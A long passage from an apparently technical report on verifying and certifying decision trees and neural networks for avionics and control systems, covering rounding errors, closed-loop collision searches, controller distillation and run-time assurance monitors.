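for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f(x′) gives the same label as f(x)

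This avoids having to define a runway, but only because a person has already labelled the images. As with ensembles, the proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of those images.

The neighbourhoods are also small. One group of VNN-COMP networks, trained in a way that makes proofs easier, classifies photographs into ten categories. One of these networks is right on 83.5% of undisturbed test images, and on 66.0% it is both right and provably robust when each colour value can change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Fog would change many pixels by far more than 8 steps.

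Some researchers use physical disturbances instead. In one group of problems, a camera moves slightly while the network identifies an indoor object. The researchers calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take during the movement, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 requirements. These disturbances are closer to what happens to a real camera, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which an aircraft on approach covers in less than a millionth of a second.

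For object detectors, even the local requirement can allow some detection errors. VNN-COMP includes a much reduced version of YOLOv2, the network in the runway sign classifier. This version takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, and the requirement holds if at least one box still identifies the same object after the disturbance. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but the requirement does not rule out extra boxes around objects that are not there.

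### Requirements on physical inputs

A second reply is to verify functions whose inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles and prove that a property holds for every input in that range, not only for those near a test example.

The aircraft-parts predictor in the table is similar. Collins Aerospace supplied it to VNN-COMP as a realistic avionics example. It uses a series of sensor readings to estimate how much longer a part will last. Some of its requirements are local, but others require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. Several tools settled all 62 problems, and the network violated 17 of the requirements.

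A proof about ACAS Xu does not cover the source of its inputs. If a camera and another network estimate the distance to the intruder, the proof assumes that the estimate is right, and the problem of defining an aircraft in an image then applies to the other network. The requirements also cover only part of the networks' behaviour. The original table describes that behaviour unusually completely, but it stores values only at separate points. Katz and colleagues note that the networks can sometimes do better than the table because they are continuous, so agreement with the table is not always the right requirement.

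Proofs of this kind also concern one output at a time. Sasaki et al. point out that VNN-COMP deals with such open-loop requirements. A proof that each advisory is reasonable therefore does not establish that a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart.

### Using a simulator as the specification

The third reply is an attempt to extend physical requirements to cameras. Engineers connect an image-generating program to the network's input and verify the two together. The combined function takes a few physical quantities as inputs, so engineers can state a requirement without mentioning pixels.

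VNN-COMP includes a controller that uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre of a taxiway. A generative network, trained to produce realistic images, turns four numbers into a picture of the taxiway. Two give the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. The controller's output must stay within a margin of a simple linear formula, which engineers can analyse more easily than the network. This requirement held in 59 of 60 regions.

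In another example, a generative network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate should match the chosen distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 requirements, refuted 12 and could not decide one. A refutation does not show which network is wrong, because the generative network may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

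This method can cover a continuous range of positions, which no collection of labelled images can do. But the proof applies to generated pictures, not to what the camera will see. Two numbers cannot represent every combination of fog, glare, snow and worn paint. A generative network also learns from data, so if the data contain no snow, its pictures probably won't either. The applicant would be using one learned component to specify another. The same difficulty arises when an AI model labels the training data.

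A conventional simulator, written from the physics of light and lenses, would be a more independent specification, but it would make verification harder because the verifier would have to bound the simulator's calculations as well as the network's. In either case, someone has to compare the simulator's images with real ones to show that it is accurate enough, and that comparison provides statistical evidence.

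All three replies are useful, and an applicant could combine them to show that a runway detector behaves sensibly near its test images and across a simulated range of approaches, but this would not prove that the detector finds runways. For a perception function at level A, this gap seems more serious than any limit on the size of network a verifier can handle.

### Which advantages do trees keep?

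For functions with a few physical inputs, tree ensembles have lost most of their advantage over neural networks in verification speed. VoTE checked the ensembles that imitate ACAS Xu in seconds or minutes, while Reluplex had sometimes needed hours or days for the ACAS Xu networks. Several tools can now check any of the ten requirements on those networks within two minutes. The comparison is rough because these tools ran on newer computers with graphics processors.

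The change extends beyond ACAS Xu. VNN-COMP also has 12 problems on small control networks with two to six inputs and up to 4,000 parameters, where the requirement must hold for every state the system can be in. α,β-CROWN proved the requirement in six problems and refuted it in the other six. As with ensembles, having few inputs helps more than having few parameters. Five tools settled all 32 problems on a group of two-input networks, the largest of which has 67 million parameters, many of them zero.

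Decision trees have no verification advantage over neural networks for images. VoTE's successful proofs cover changes to only a small window of pixels, while network verifiers can often handle small changes to every pixel at once. Trees also leave the specification problem for images unsolved, but it seldom comes up because engineers rarely use trees for them.

Neural networks and tree ensembles differ less on requirements that compare two inputs. Engineers use the VNN-LIB language to state requirements for more than a dozen verifiers, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Until a new version appeared in 2026, VNN-LIB could not express requirements that involve running the same network twice, such as monotonicity. That year's verification competition included 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools refuted every one. Engineers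 can make a ReLU network monotone by forbidding negative weights, much as they can force every tree in an ensemble to be monotone, but this restricts what the network can learn.

A single tree still has the advantage that an applicant can estimate the checking time from the number of leaves, which no one can reliably do for a network. In one test of 60,000 robustness requirements on six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of the requirements within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% of those for the worst network. Rewriting a network without changing its outputs can also make it harder to verify. An applicant who has proved every requirement may therefore find that the proofs no longer finish after retraining, a problem that tree ensembles share.

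The checking program for a single tree is also much simpler than a network verifier. It only has to compare the limits of boxes, so engineers could review it line by line or write it twice. A network verifier combines bound propagation, optimisation and parallel computing, and some of the leading tools also call commercial solvers. Proof checkers should reduce this difference, but an applicant would still have to qualify the checker.

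Being able to read a small decision tree is just as valuable when verification is faster, because a reviewer may notice a dangerous rule that no written requirement prohibits. The reviewer could not find a comparable mistake by reading the 13,000 parameters of an ACAS Xu network.

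## Does a proof about the model hold for the running device?

A verifier proves a property of a mathematical function. The device runs a program that may only approximate that function. The program's output moves a vehicle, and that movement changes the program's next input. A proof about the model therefore doesn't establish that the program behaves as the function does, or that a series of individually acceptable outputs keeps the vehicle safe.

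### Rounding can invalidate a proof

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the operations. In double precision (64 bits per number), adding 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded to 2⁵³. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1.

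Many verifiers treat the device's arithmetic as exact. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding errors can break the resulting guarantees. They took images for which a verifier had proved a network robust, and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer, and added tiny random changes to try to make rounding errors cause a misclassification. They tested 64 images on five implementations of the network, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 cases, the running network misclassified an image that the verifier had proved safe. Every implementation failed at least once, and a fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the failures.

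These images lie extremely close to a decision boundary, so an aircraft would rarely encounter one by chance. Jia and Rinard reject adding a small safety margin, such as proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. They argue that such a margin guarantees nothing because some networks magnify rounding errors far more than others.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately built networks whose answers depend on the precision or order of the arithmetic. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above to a classifier of handwritten digits. One result of the sum leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, and the other makes them wrong. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when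 it received the images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order in which the software added the numbers. All eight verifiers in the study missed the change of precision and the hardest of three changes of order.

An applicant who trained the network has little reason to fear this kind of sabotage. But the experiment shows that a verifier that is sound for real numbers can be unsound for the device. Urban and Miné expect this limitation to be stated explicitly for any tool that has it.

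Szász and colleagues also proved that simple bound propagation covers the device's actual output if the device always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for the worst one, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. This favours the conservative avionics practice of running plain loops on a single processor core, which is slow but gives the verifier a definite calculation to follow. The compiler must also preserve the order, as a verified compiler such as CompCert does. Some optimisation settings let other compilers rearrange floating-point sums.

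### Quantised networks and whole-number trees

Quantisation replaces a model's floating-point numbers with small whole numbers multiplied by a fixed step. This saves memory and runs quickly on cheap processors, but it changes the model. If a battery network scored CUT at 0.512 and REDUCE at 0.508, a step of 0.01 would round both scores to 0.51, and a proof that CUT scores higher would no longer hold. Rounding errors also add up. If a neuron has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, and quantisation moves each weight by up to 0.005, the neuron's sum can move by up to 0.5.

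An applicant should therefore verify the quantised network instead of the original. This can make the proof more reliable, because whole-number addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in memory. For floating-point devices, Jia and Rinard similarly suggest restricting a network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough that rounding each sum to the nearest multiple removes all the error. They note, however, that there is much less research on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones.

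A single decision tree only compares inputs with thresholds, so rounding errors cannot build up inside it. Engineers can often convert it to whole numbers exactly. Suppose the battery's temperature sensor reports a count k of quarter-degrees above −20 °C. The test T ≤ 60.1 then becomes k ≤ 320.4, which is the same as k ≤ 320 because k is a whole number. The converted tree gives the same output as the original for every reading the sensor can produce, so every proof about those readings carries over. Floating-point inputs also allow whole-number comparisons. For positive numbers in the standard format, the stored bit patterns, read as whole numbers, have the same order as the numbers themselves.

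Rounding can still affect trees, though. If the sensor reports a true temperature of 80.1 °C as 80.0, the repaired battery tree may reduce the current when it should cut the battery off. The proof still holds for the reported temperature, but to make it hold for the true temperature, engineers would have to lower the threshold by the sensor's largest error.

A failed calculation can also produce the special floating-point value "not a number", for which every ≤ or > comparison is false. If the programmer writes the tree's first test as "T ≤ 60", this value goes down the hot branch. If the programmer writes "T > 60" and swaps the branches, it goes down the cool branch, and the controller may output CONTINUE. On paper, the two programs are the same tree. The separate check on the sensor readings has to catch this case.

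Differences in number format are more likely to affect tree ensembles than single trees because ensembles add scores. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani compared VoTE with Silva, they found that VoTE stored leaf values as 64-bit floating-point numbers, while Silva stored them as 32-bit whole numbers and rescaled them during the analysis. They had to add the same rescaling to VoTE so that both tools checked the same model. Engineers can avoid most of these problems by rounding the scores to whole numbers and then verifying the rounded ensemble.

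### Generating the code and bounding its running time

Someone has to turn the verified model into a program. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues write in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* that the dominant machine-learning frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, rely on extra modules for this step that are proprietary or opaque. AIDGE is an open French platform meant to generate code suitable for certification. Its designers want every operation to be repeatable, including the random choices in training. They also want each network layer to keep the same name from the model to the source code, so a reviewer can trace the running program back to the model. These were plans in 2024, and the project runs until 2027.

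Predictable C code for a network consists of tables of constants and loops whose lengths are fixed before compilation. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, so every run takes

5 × 50 + 5 × 50 × 50 + 50 × 5 = 13,000 multiplications

An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6 takes at most 600 comparisons and 100 additions. These counts don't determine the running time, because fetching a number from main memory can take much longer than using it. A tool such as aiT accounts for memory delays when it calculates the worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long the compiled program can run. It needs a detailed model of the processor, and Perotto and colleagues propose storing a description of the caches, cores and memory bus with each AIDGE project.

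The tree ensemble will usually be faster than the network, but a tight limit on its running time may be harder to prove because a large tree jumps between distant parts of memory along a path that depends on the input. A network reads its weights in the same order on every run.

### Checking the generator and the verifier

Under the usual rules for tools, a code generator needs more evidence than a verifier, unless engineers check its output. This check is simple for a tree, because a short program can read the generated "if" statements, rebuild the tree and compare it with the verified model. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked their file conversions the same way, translating each model back and confirming that it matched the original. For a network, a program can compare the tables of weights, and engineers can verify the loops once as ordinary software and reuse them.

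A verifier's usual output is a single "yes", which engineers cannot check in this way. They need the written-out proof, or proof certificate, that a small checker can confirm. The two-neuron network from the earlier example, with y = h₁ + h₂ and the requirement that y be at most 1.5, shows what a certificate contains. It splits the inputs into two cases. When x₁ is at least x₂, y equals x₁ − x₂, so a violation would need x₁ − x₂ > 1.5. The certificate lists two known limits for the checker to add:

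x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0, which give x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1

This contradicts the assumed violation, and the other case is symmetric. The certificate supplies the cases and the limits, so the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that each sum leads to a contradiction. It can do this in exact fractions. A certificate for a realistic network may contain a huge number of cases, but each step stays this simple.

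A certificate protects against mistakes in the verifier but not against rounding on the device. Some of Szász and colleagues' sabotaged networks could pass with a valid certificate, because they behave well in real-number arithmetic. The certificate has to describe the calculation the device performs, which is another reason to verify the quantised version.

### Acceptable advisories can still lead to a collision

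Katz and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu networks one advisory at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether following successive advisories in a closed loop prevents collisions.

The setup makes the task easy for the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the other aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. Each encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart. An encounter counts as a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

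Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided the collision states into about 1.27 million groups and, for each group, looked for states a second earlier that could have led to it, then for states a second before those. To keep the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. They could then run the network at each grid point instead of analysing its layers.

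The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the collisions also occurred in the original system without the grid. In one case, a faster intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned the aircraft back into it. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder had jumped from −180° to +180°, both of which mean "directly behind". Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

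Random simulation is a poor substitute for such a search. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 collisions on average, but most batches of that size produced none when the aircraft were closing vertically as well as horizontally.

Bak and Tran proved safety when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. This proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs to a grid, so the device would have to round them in the same way. The approach could still appeal to applicants because it works for networks of any size and perhaps for other models. It also runs the network, so it accounts for rounding errors in the network's calculations, provided that the checking computer and the device calculate in the same way.

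However, the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger circle in less than half a second, so a collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states could cover the time in between.

### Decision trees in a closed loop

Checking what a decision tree does over time is far harder than checking a single output. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that no algorithm can always decide whether a tree keeps a system safe forever, even if the tree's output directly sets how fast each quantity in the system changes. The quantities can act as a computer's memory and the tree's tests as its program, so such an algorithm would have to predict what any program will eventually do. With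 a time limit, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so researchers believe no method solves every case in polynomial time.

The tool tracks a set of possible states instead of a single one. At each decision, it passes the set through the tree and splits it wherever it straddles a threshold. It then calculates a region containing every state each part could reach before the next decision, so it also detects a drone that leaves its corridor and returns between two decisions. A tree with six leaves could produce 6¹⁰ sets, or about 60 million, after ten decisions, but in practice most sets fall into only one or a few leaves.

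| Task | Nodes in the tree | Average time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a quadrotor along a planned path | 177 | 84 seconds |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 5 | 15 seconds |
| Swinging a two-link pendulum up to a set height | 7 and 9 | 101 and 113 seconds |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 9 | 7 seconds |

Elsewhere the paper gives 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor, but either time is practical. For the pole, no new states appeared after a while in the tool's analysis, which proves that the tree balances it forever. The tool could not verify the harder task of starting with the pole hanging down. Schilling and colleagues concede that the control tasks they verified are relatively simple.

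The quadrotor tree imitates a neural network that other researchers had verified by splitting the starting region into 16 parts, which took between 10 and 59 minutes each. That comparison favours the tree, but trees have a disadvantage in a closed loop. A set of states tends to stay together under a network, which usually gives similar outputs for similar states, but a tree can give very different outputs on either side of a threshold. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of threshold crossings affects the difficulty of verification more than the size of the tree does.

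Good average performance can be misleading. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) selected six tree-based controllers that balanced a pole almost perfectly in tests. They could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and one proof stopped after 27. Another controller failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a thousand test runs would almost certainly miss the problem.

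VESPA uses such failures to improve the tree, tracing each possible violation back to earlier states and retraining the tree from there. On the pole task, this raised the average proof length from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, but in most runs the verifier ran out of memory before it could extend the proof further. On the valley task, it produced a tree with a complete 200-step proof in 53 of 60 runs. Retraining without the traced failures did so in 46, so much of the gain comes from repeating the cycle of training and proof.

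*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* adapts a method first developed for neural networks so that it works on tree ensembles. The adapted method groups states by yes-or-no facts, such as whether a distance is below some limit, and uses a solver made for tree ensembles to work out which groups of states can follow each group.

### Proving the physics first

Instead of following states step by step, engineers can first work out what any safe controller must do. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the idea with a car at position p that must stay above zero. The controller chooses a velocity v at least every T seconds. Until its next choice, the car stays between p and p + vT, so it is safe if

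p + vT > 0

The same argument applies at every later choice, so a controller that always meets this condition keeps the car safe forever. The proof does not depend on how the controller works. It is consistent with Schilling and colleagues' result, which rules out an automatic method that works for every system but does not prevent people from constructing a proof for a particular system.

Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, to do the same for a car following another on a motorway. Let v be the car's speed and b the braking it can always achieve. Let w be the speed of the car ahead, B its strongest possible braking and L the length of a car. The controller may hold its speed for up to T seconds if the gap between the cars' positions satisfies

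gap > v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + vT + L

The first two terms give the difference between the cars' stopping distances, and the third is the distance covered before the controller can react. With both cars at 30 metres per second, b = 4, B = 5, T = 1 and L = 5, the gap must exceed 57.5 metres.

They then tried to prove that a neural network always meets such conditions when it chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating, but the verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network violated them. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking could have avoided. A second, smaller network, trained with more emergency braking by the traffic ahead, had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions where it violated the conditions.

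The proof about the physics was still useful. Without an override, the first network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 drives behind a car that braked hard. When Prebet and colleagues used the condition to override the network's unsafe choices, it did not crash in any of them.

### Which gaps does a tree narrow?

The motorway condition would be much easier to check for a decision tree than for a network. Suppose a leaf keeps the car's speed constant whenever the gap is above 110 metres, v is at most 30 and w is at least 20. The required gap grows with v and shrinks as w rises, so within the leaf it is largest when v = 30 and w = 20. With the same values as before, that gap is 107.5 metres, so the whole leaf is safe. The check takes one calculation per leaf, whereas the analysis took hours for each network, although those networks also received data on other cars. However, the true boundary is curved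 and a tree's regions have straight edges, so the tree needs many leaves or has to brake earlier than necessary.

A tree therefore narrows the gap between the model and its code, and it can simplify the step from a condition on the controller to a proof, but it doesn't make the description of the physical world more accurate. Prebet and colleagues found that in their simulator's default configuration, the "brake" action could speed the car up. When the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking lowered the target to 15, so the car accelerated. In 221 other simulated cases, the car braked as the proof requires but still crashed because the simulator's time steps were coarse. These crashes disappeared with finer steps.

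In those cases Prebet and colleagues blamed the simulator, but they accept that the formal model can also be wrong. If worn brakes or a wet road reduce braking below the assumed value of b, a car with a fully verified decision tree can hit the car in front, just as one with a neural network can.

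## What does choosing a tree cost, and can a mixed design avoid the cost?

A decision tree makes certification evidence easier to produce, but that evidence doesn't help if the component performs badly. The loss in performance from choosing a tree depends mainly on the kind of input.

### Images and tables of readings

Trees do badly on raw images. *Deep Forest* (Zhou and Feng, 2017) reports that a random forest correctly labelled about 50% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, while a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, labelled about 94% correctly. The gap was smaller on handwritten digits, which are all centred and much the same size. The forest got about 97% right and an early image network about 99%.

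The difference arises because each test in a tree uses one pixel, so if an aircraft moves a little to the left in the picture, the tree needs a different set of tests to recognise it. An image network applies the same small filters everywhere, so it has to learn each pattern only once. Zhou and Feng reached 69% on the photographs by scanning them with sliding windows and stacking forests in layers, but people could not read the resulting model. A tree loses too much accuracy to be used as a runway detector.

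Many embedded functions take a short list of numbers instead, such as temperatures, speeds and pressures. For a long time, boosted trees generally performed best on such data. In the title of a 2022 paper, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux asked why tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data.

Their newest rivals are tabular foundation models, large networks that developers train once on many tables and that can then make predictions about a new table without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports better results than tuned boosted trees on TabArena, a continuously updated benchmark, and *TabFM* (2026) describes another such model.

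That lead is hard to use on an embedded processor. A tabular foundation model typically takes the training records as part of its input, so the device would have to store those records, or something computed from them, along with a large network. A modestly sized boosted ensemble can make a prediction with a few hundred comparisons. The stored records would also become part of the certified product, because changing one could change any output.

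*Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) describes a more practical use, which is to distil a foundation model into boosted trees that run on an ordinary processor. Distilling here means training the trees to reproduce the foundation model's outputs. The foundation model does not run on the device, so the device benefits from it only as far as the trees match those outputs.

These comparisons concern ensembles, so an applicant who wants a single readable tree may have to give up some more accuracy.

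### Is the trade-off overstated?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people accept this loss too readily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that when the inputs have a clear meaning, a readable model is often about as accurate as a complex one. In her best-known example, a short list of rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts have used.

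Rudin also gives reasons to expect this. When many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Engineers who can read a model also notice mistakes in the data, correct them and train a better model. And an explanation added to an unreadable model cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself.

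Her claim doesn't cover pixel data, so the results on photographs don't contradict it. A more serious objection is that a simple, accurate model may exist but be hard to find, because finding the best small tree is NP-hard. The abundance of good models also makes trees unstable when engineers retrain them.

For safety functions, average accuracy also says little about the cost, because all of a tree's extra errors might occur in hot batteries.

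The rearrest example may also make simple models look better than they are. Nobody can predict rearrest well, so a complex model can gain little over a simple one. The right command for a machine often depends precisely on its state, and a complex model may then gain more.

The trees that Ringer and Tokic trained to imitate neural networks provide a test of this. On most of their ten simulated control tasks, the full-sized trees scored close to the networks. Some examples (higher scores are better):

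| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | −101 | −102 |
| Propelling a jointed swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft with on–off engines | 149 | 233 |
| Running on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree's score was only 56% of the network's in the running task and 46% in the walking task. Its walking score also varied far more from run to run. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably responsible. A tree with 1,024 leaves can issue at most 1,024 different commands, which may be too few to coordinate several joints. So Rudin's claim seems to hold for the simpler control tasks but not for the most complicated ones, at least with trees small enough for a person to review.

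### How engineers distil a controller

Fitting a tree requires labelled examples, but for many control tasks nobody knows the right command in every state. A neural network can learn such a task by trial and error, and its commands can then serve as the labels.

The obvious method, running the network and fitting a tree to the recorded states and commands, often works badly. Suppose the network balances a pole almost perfectly, so the records show the pole only when it is nearly upright. If the tree then gives a slightly worse command, the pole leans further than it ever did in the records, and the tree has no examples of what to do in that position.

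VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues used to extract the Pong tree mentioned earlier, deals with this by repeating the exercise with the tree in control:

1. Run the network, record the states that occur and label each one with the network's command.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree and record the states that it reaches.
4. Label those states with the commands the network would have given, and add them to the examples.
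5. Fit a new tree to all the examples and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. Let Q(s, a) be the network's estimate of the total future reward if the controller takes action a in state s and the network takes over afterwards. In the version that Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) give in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, the penalty for the tree's choice in state s is

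max over a of Q(s, a) − Q(s, tree(s))

Suppose that for a cool battery, CONTINUE is worth 100 and REDUCE is worth 98. Choosing REDUCE by mistake then loses 2. If, for a very hot battery, CUT is worth 90 and CONTINUE is worth −1,000, choosing CONTINUE loses 1,090. With a limited number of leaves, the fitting program will use them on the hot battery first.

These weights are only as accurate as the network's estimates. If hot batteries were rare in the network's training, its estimate for CONTINUE may be far too high, and wrongly choosing CONTINUE will then get too little weight in the tree's training. Step 3 also puts an untested tree in control, so engineers would normally run that step in a simulator, and the simulator's errors would affect the resulting tree.

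### A tree that runs a power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) applied distillation to a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. When a line carries too much power, the controller can reconnect equipment inside a substation so that some of the power takes another path. It has 219 actions to choose from.

They trained a network by trial and error and recorded its choices only when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, so that the tree would learn mostly from difficult moments. They fitted the models to these records once, without VIPER's further rounds. They then ran each controller on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks, with a decision every five minutes.

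| Controller | Size | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking no action | – | 3 |
| Network | Two layers of 256 neurons | 37 |
| Decision tree | 100 leaves | 59 |
| Random forest | 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total | 59 |

The tree did better than the network it copied, even though it chose the network's preferred action in only 78% of the test states. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished training and was still choosing partly at random, whereas the tree always does the same thing in the same state. A fully trained network might therefore have beaten the tree, so the result doesn't rule out a loss of performance from using a tree. The forest wasn't worth using, since it needed nearly a thousand times as many nodes to perform as well as the tree.

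In one episode, the tree completed the three weeks but briefly pushed a line's load above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so an episode with one can still score well. The tree mostly tests which equipment is connected where, while the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. The tree can therefore fail to distinguish two states with the same connections but different loads. An engineer could in principle find this weakness by reading the tree, but would need a model of the grid to work out which leaves are dangerous.

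Dmitruka and Freivalds consider the tree the most attractive practical result of their study, but they don't consider it a safety-certified controller. They would add filters to block dangerous actions and a conservative fallback for unfamiliar conditions. So making a controller readable may not remove the need for the kind of protection an unreadable one requires.

### Giving up a fixed amount of performance

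Engineers who have a full mathematical model of the system can decide in advance how much performance to give up for a smaller tree. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, present a tool that does this for Markov decision processes. These are models that list a system's states, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what happens next. If V is the best achievable probability of success and V(tree) is the tree's, the tool guarantees

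|V − V(tree)| ≤ ε

It first computes an optimal controller. Next it discards states that the controller never reaches or where the choice makes little or no difference, and fits a tree to the rest. It then prunes the tree, recalculating the probability of success each time, and stops before the loss exceeds ε.

In one example, a robot must cross a hillside, and each move has a 10% chance of making it slide downhill towards obstacles. The older version of the tool needed 33 nodes to describe the optimal controller. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough, and they amount to "go up to the top edge, then right, then down".

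Kinská and colleagues tried the tool on 38 standard problems and counted a tree as explainable if it had at most 15 nodes. They got such a tree for 15 problems with no loss allowed, for 28 with ε at one in a million, and for 30 with ε at one in 100. For 18 problems, a single node was enough at the loosest setting. Much of the reduction in size comes from dropping decisions that hardly matter, so engineers can get smaller trees without accepting a large loss.

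A safety function still needs a very small ε. If success means avoiding a catastrophe during a one-hour flight, even an ε of one in a million is 1,000 times the usual limit for catastrophic failures. The tool also keeps the tree small by ignoring states the system rarely reaches, which may be the dangerous ones. When the tree outputs an action that isn't available, the controller picks one at random, so an applicant would probably have to replace that step with a fixed rule and recalculate the loss.

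### Abrupt switching

A tree's output jumps whenever an input crosses a threshold. That suits a battery cut-off, because it has only three outputs, but it can be a problem when the output is a force or an angle.

Al-Tamari and Kadour show the effect in a student project on balancing a pole. They distilled a network into a tree with at most seven tests on any path. The tree never dropped the pole in 50 trials, so the usual measure shows no loss in performance. But the network held the pole almost still with small, smooth corrections, while the tree kept swinging it back and forth by rapidly reversing the force. The paper reports swings of about 0.5 radians, which can't be right, because a trial ends once the pole tilts about 0.21 radians. The rapid reversals are still plausible, since such a tree can produce at most 128 different forces. In a real machine, such reversals would wear out motors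 and gears.

Engineers can reduce the problem without giving up the tree. Al-Tamari and Kadour added an input that combines the pole's angle with its rotation speed, which let a shallow tree follow a diagonal boundary that would otherwise take many steps. A filter could also smooth the commands, but it would delay them slightly, and any proof about the machine's motion would have to account for that delay.

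### Keeping the complex model and bounding it

Engineers who can't accept these drawbacks can keep the complex model and limit what it can do. The usual pattern is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex one before the machine becomes unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as constraining the learned controller's authority rather than making it fully verifiable.

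ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for using this pattern in aircraft, where engineers call it run-time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the 2021 edition and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for such systems. The pattern works like this:

1. The complex function, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
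2. A monitor reads the state of the machine and checks whether the fallback could still keep it safe if the command went ahead.
3. If so, a switch passes the command on. If not, the switch connects the fallback.
4. The fallback brings the machine to a safe condition. Some designs later hand control back.

The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so engineers have to develop them to the level that the hazard requires. They can then treat the complex function as a black box.

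Deciding when to switch to the fallback is the hard part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety limit, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on. A driverless tractor moving at 5 metres per second towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable, because the fallback can't stop it in time.

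Suppose the tractor can always brake at 2 metres per second squared. From 5 metres per second it needs

5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres

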